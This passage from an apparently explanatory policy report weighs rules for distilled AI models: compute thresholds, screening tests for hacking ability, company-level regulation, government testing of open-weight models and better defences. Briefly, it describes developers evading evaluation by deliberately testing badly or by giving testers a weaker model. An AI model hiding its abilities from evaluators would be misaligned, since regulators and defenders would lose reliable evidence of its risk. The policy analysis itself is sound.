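| Fourfold | 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
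| Tenfold | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Even a modest adjustment would put the Chinese model over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while the start-up's model would cross it only if the saving were more than fivefold. Neither model would reach the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

The start-up would probably escape oversight in the EU anyway, because its fine-tuning used about 0.04% of the base model's compute, far below the EU's one-third guideline for modified models. Even a tenth of that guideline would be a limit of about 3%. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, but the start-up would fall below that threshold too.

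The tenfold figure is uncertain. It rests largely on student models that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student may be less capable. In one cited set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Tenfold is probably too high for general ability and too low for some narrow skills, such as competition maths, where Epoch AI estimated a saving of at least a hundredfold.

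Regulators could manage the adjustment, at least at first. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10<sup>24</sup>. But Pistillo and Villalobos warn that the number of organisations using these cheap techniques could grow quickly, since a team of six built one of the distilled models they discuss.

### Proving which teacher a developer used

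Pistillo and Villalobos also offer a simpler rule that would cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold. The rule could reach the start-up if its model learned from a large closed model. But it would also reach a university team that trained a small model on 5,000 answers, unless the law exempted small projects.

The rule could miss models further down the distillation chain. Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates to be below both the EU and American thresholds. If some of Kimi's ability came from Claude, a rule based only on Inkling's immediate teacher would not count Claude's contribution.

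Both proposals work only if a regulator knows that distillation took place. The teacher model's provider may have records of the queries, but those don't show which answers the developer trained on.

The House bill would let officials infer the purpose of queries from their volume, coordination, and timing relative to another model's development. Timing can mislead, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 showed. A law could make the purpose easier to establish by requiring developers to keep records of every model whose outputs they train on. Keeping these records would be a small burden, but a dishonest developer could leave a model out.

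### Testing ability instead of counting compute

If a law's duties depended on what a model can do, regulators wouldn't need to know how its developer built it. The European Commission's power to designate models provides a partial basis for this. But someone would have to test a great many models, most of them harmless.

A short screening test could keep wider oversight affordable. Every developer covered by the rule would run the test before release, and only models that reached a set score would need a full evaluation. Suppose developers screen 1,000 models at $1,000 each, and 2% of those models need a full evaluation at $200,000 each. The total would be $5 million, compared with $200 million for fully evaluating every model.

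Hacking suits this approach because software can check the results. The screen could give a model one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and any complete exploit would trigger a full evaluation. This would probably separate GLM-5.2, which built no complete exploits in the published results, from GLM-5.3, whose success rate implies about five. The cost can also be low. Ten attempts at a simulated company network would cost $460 at the $46 per run that UK AISI reported for GLM-5.2.

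Screening models for biological capabilities is harder. Many open-weight models already do well on academic science questions, so a knowledge test would send too many of them to full evaluation. A test of practical laboratory help is expensive because experts have to judge the answers, and publishing the questions could be risky.

A developer could also get a low score by testing its model badly, deliberately or through inexperience. A regulator could reduce this problem by supplying the testing software and checking a random sample of results. Developers would have to repeat the screen after major post-training, because it can add as much hacking ability as it did for GLM-5.3.

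The hardest choice is who must run the test. Requiring it only of developers who train large base models would miss a start-up that modifies someone else's model. Extending the requirement to anyone who modifies a large base model would cover thousands of customer-service assistants. One compromise would be to exempt modified models whose coding and science scores have barely changed. This would miss some models with narrow hacking skills but spare most small developers.

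### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the largest AI developers as companies rather than model by model. Whether a company is covered could depend on how much it spends each year on AI research and development. Its duties would apply to its work as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

This would close some gaps in the current laws. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a powerful teacher, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student below the threshold. A rule that applied to the whole company could cover both models. A spending test would also catch a well-funded start-up with too few customers to reach the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

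A spending threshold would miss most small distillers. Even if prompts, staff and failed attempts raised the start-up's bill of about $80,000 tenfold, the project would cost less than $1 million. A threshold low enough to cover that project would also cover banks, insurers and universities that adapt models for ordinary work.

The proposal aims to oversee the companies at the frontier, so missing smaller developers isn't a fault on its own terms. To reach them, a law could impose duties on any developer that does certain things, such as training on a frontier model's outputs or selling a model for security work. The first duty would again require proof of which model's outputs the developer used, but the second would depend only on how the developer advertises and sells its model.

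### Testing published models without permission

CAISI and UK AISI already test open-weight models without the developer's consent, and governments could test many more of them regularly. According to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, the proposed China AI Power Report Act would require a yearly assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its models, for three years. The assessment would cover only Chinese AI, so American start-ups would need a separate programme.

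Running the tests need not be expensive. Giving 100 models ten attempts each at the simulated network would cost about $46,000 at GLM-5.2's rate. Paying staff to design the tests, set up each model properly and interpret the results would cost more. A government couldn't examine every modified Qwen model in depth, but it could quickly screen all the popular ones and choose the strongest for further study.

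Such tests can warn defenders, help buyers choose a model, and correct a developer's exaggerated or incomplete claims, although they can't undo a release. They could also give the European Commission the evidence it needs to designate a model below the compute threshold.

Closed models from small developers would remain hard to test. A developer could hide a distilled model's abilities from government testers by quietly giving suspicious accounts a weaker model, a technique that also protects frontier models from distillation.

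Publishing test results might also help attackers choose a model, but they can run their own tests, so keeping the results secret would mostly hurt defenders. A testing institute could warn software makers before publishing and leave out details that would help attackers.

Testing also carries a political risk. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Results would be more convincing if the institutes gave American and Chinese models the same tests and published their methods.

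### Preparing before other developers catch up

Better defences work no matter who built the model or how they trained it. A hospital that has fixed a software flaw is protected from attacks on that flaw, whether the attacker uses a small American developer's model, a Chinese one, or one downloaded months ago.

Governments can give defenders more time by making sure they hear about new abilities sooner. If UK AISI had published its Zero Energy results within 30 days of GPT-6 Astra's release, a four-month lag would have left defenders about 92 days to prepare instead of 33.

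Congress has shown some interest in this approach. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a bill from October that would also bring industry together to work on cyber defence.

The burden falls mostly on organisations that had no part in building the models. A small hospital or water company may have old equipment and no security team, so a warning alone won't help it much. Fixing widely used software at its source is more efficient, because one repair can protect thousands of customers once they install it. Governments could pay for help where organisations can't install repairs quickly.

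### Which remedies reach which developers

| Remedy | Small American developers | Foreign developers | Open weights already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make closed models harder to distill | Partly, but they can use open teachers | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| Punish foreign distillers | No | Yes, if they depend on American goods or finance | No |
| Lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models | Not if they only fine-tune a base model | Some in the EU, if it can enforce the rule | No |
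| Require a screening test | Yes, if the duty covers modified models | Only where a government can enforce it | No, unless the developer is still subject to the law |
| Regulate companies by spending | Rarely | Large ones, where a government can enforce it | No |
| Test published models without permission | Yes, if the model is available | Yes, if the model is available | Yes, but testing can't recall them |
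| Prepare defences | Reduces harm from their models | Reduces harm from their models | Reduces harm from them |

Screening is the most direct way to make small domestic developers test their models. For foreign models and those already released, government testing and better defences are more promising because they don't require the developer's cooperation.

### What small and open developers would have to bear

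A full evaluation at the assumed $200,000 would be a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, but more than twice what the start-up spent on its training data. Rules like this could leave the largest companies with fewer competitors, and those companies already forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build rival systems. Small developers have good reason to ask whether a restriction on distillation protects the public or mainly protects the largest companies.

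Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but says it needs changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. As introduced, the bill counts training on a closed model's outputs as an attack if the owner's terms forbid it. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who does this, so it could technically cover a Canadian university group as well as a large Chinese company. Even if officials never pursued such a group, its lawyers would have to consider the risk.

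Open models also make much of the relevant safety research possible. Researchers used them to study hidden traits, test probes and measure how quickly hacking ability spreads. If a law discouraged the release of open models, outsiders would be less able to check AI companies' claims. These benefits are a reason to direct the costly duties at the few models that show dangerous abilities, though they don't make a model that can build exploits safe to publish.

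Governments could lower the burden of testing by providing free automated tests, accepting a base model's results for minor modifications, and exempting small research projects that don't release a model. Developers of open models have a stronger objection to duties that continue after release. They can test a model before publishing it, but they can't monitor every copy or withdraw one that someone misuses, so requiring this would in practice forbid open release.
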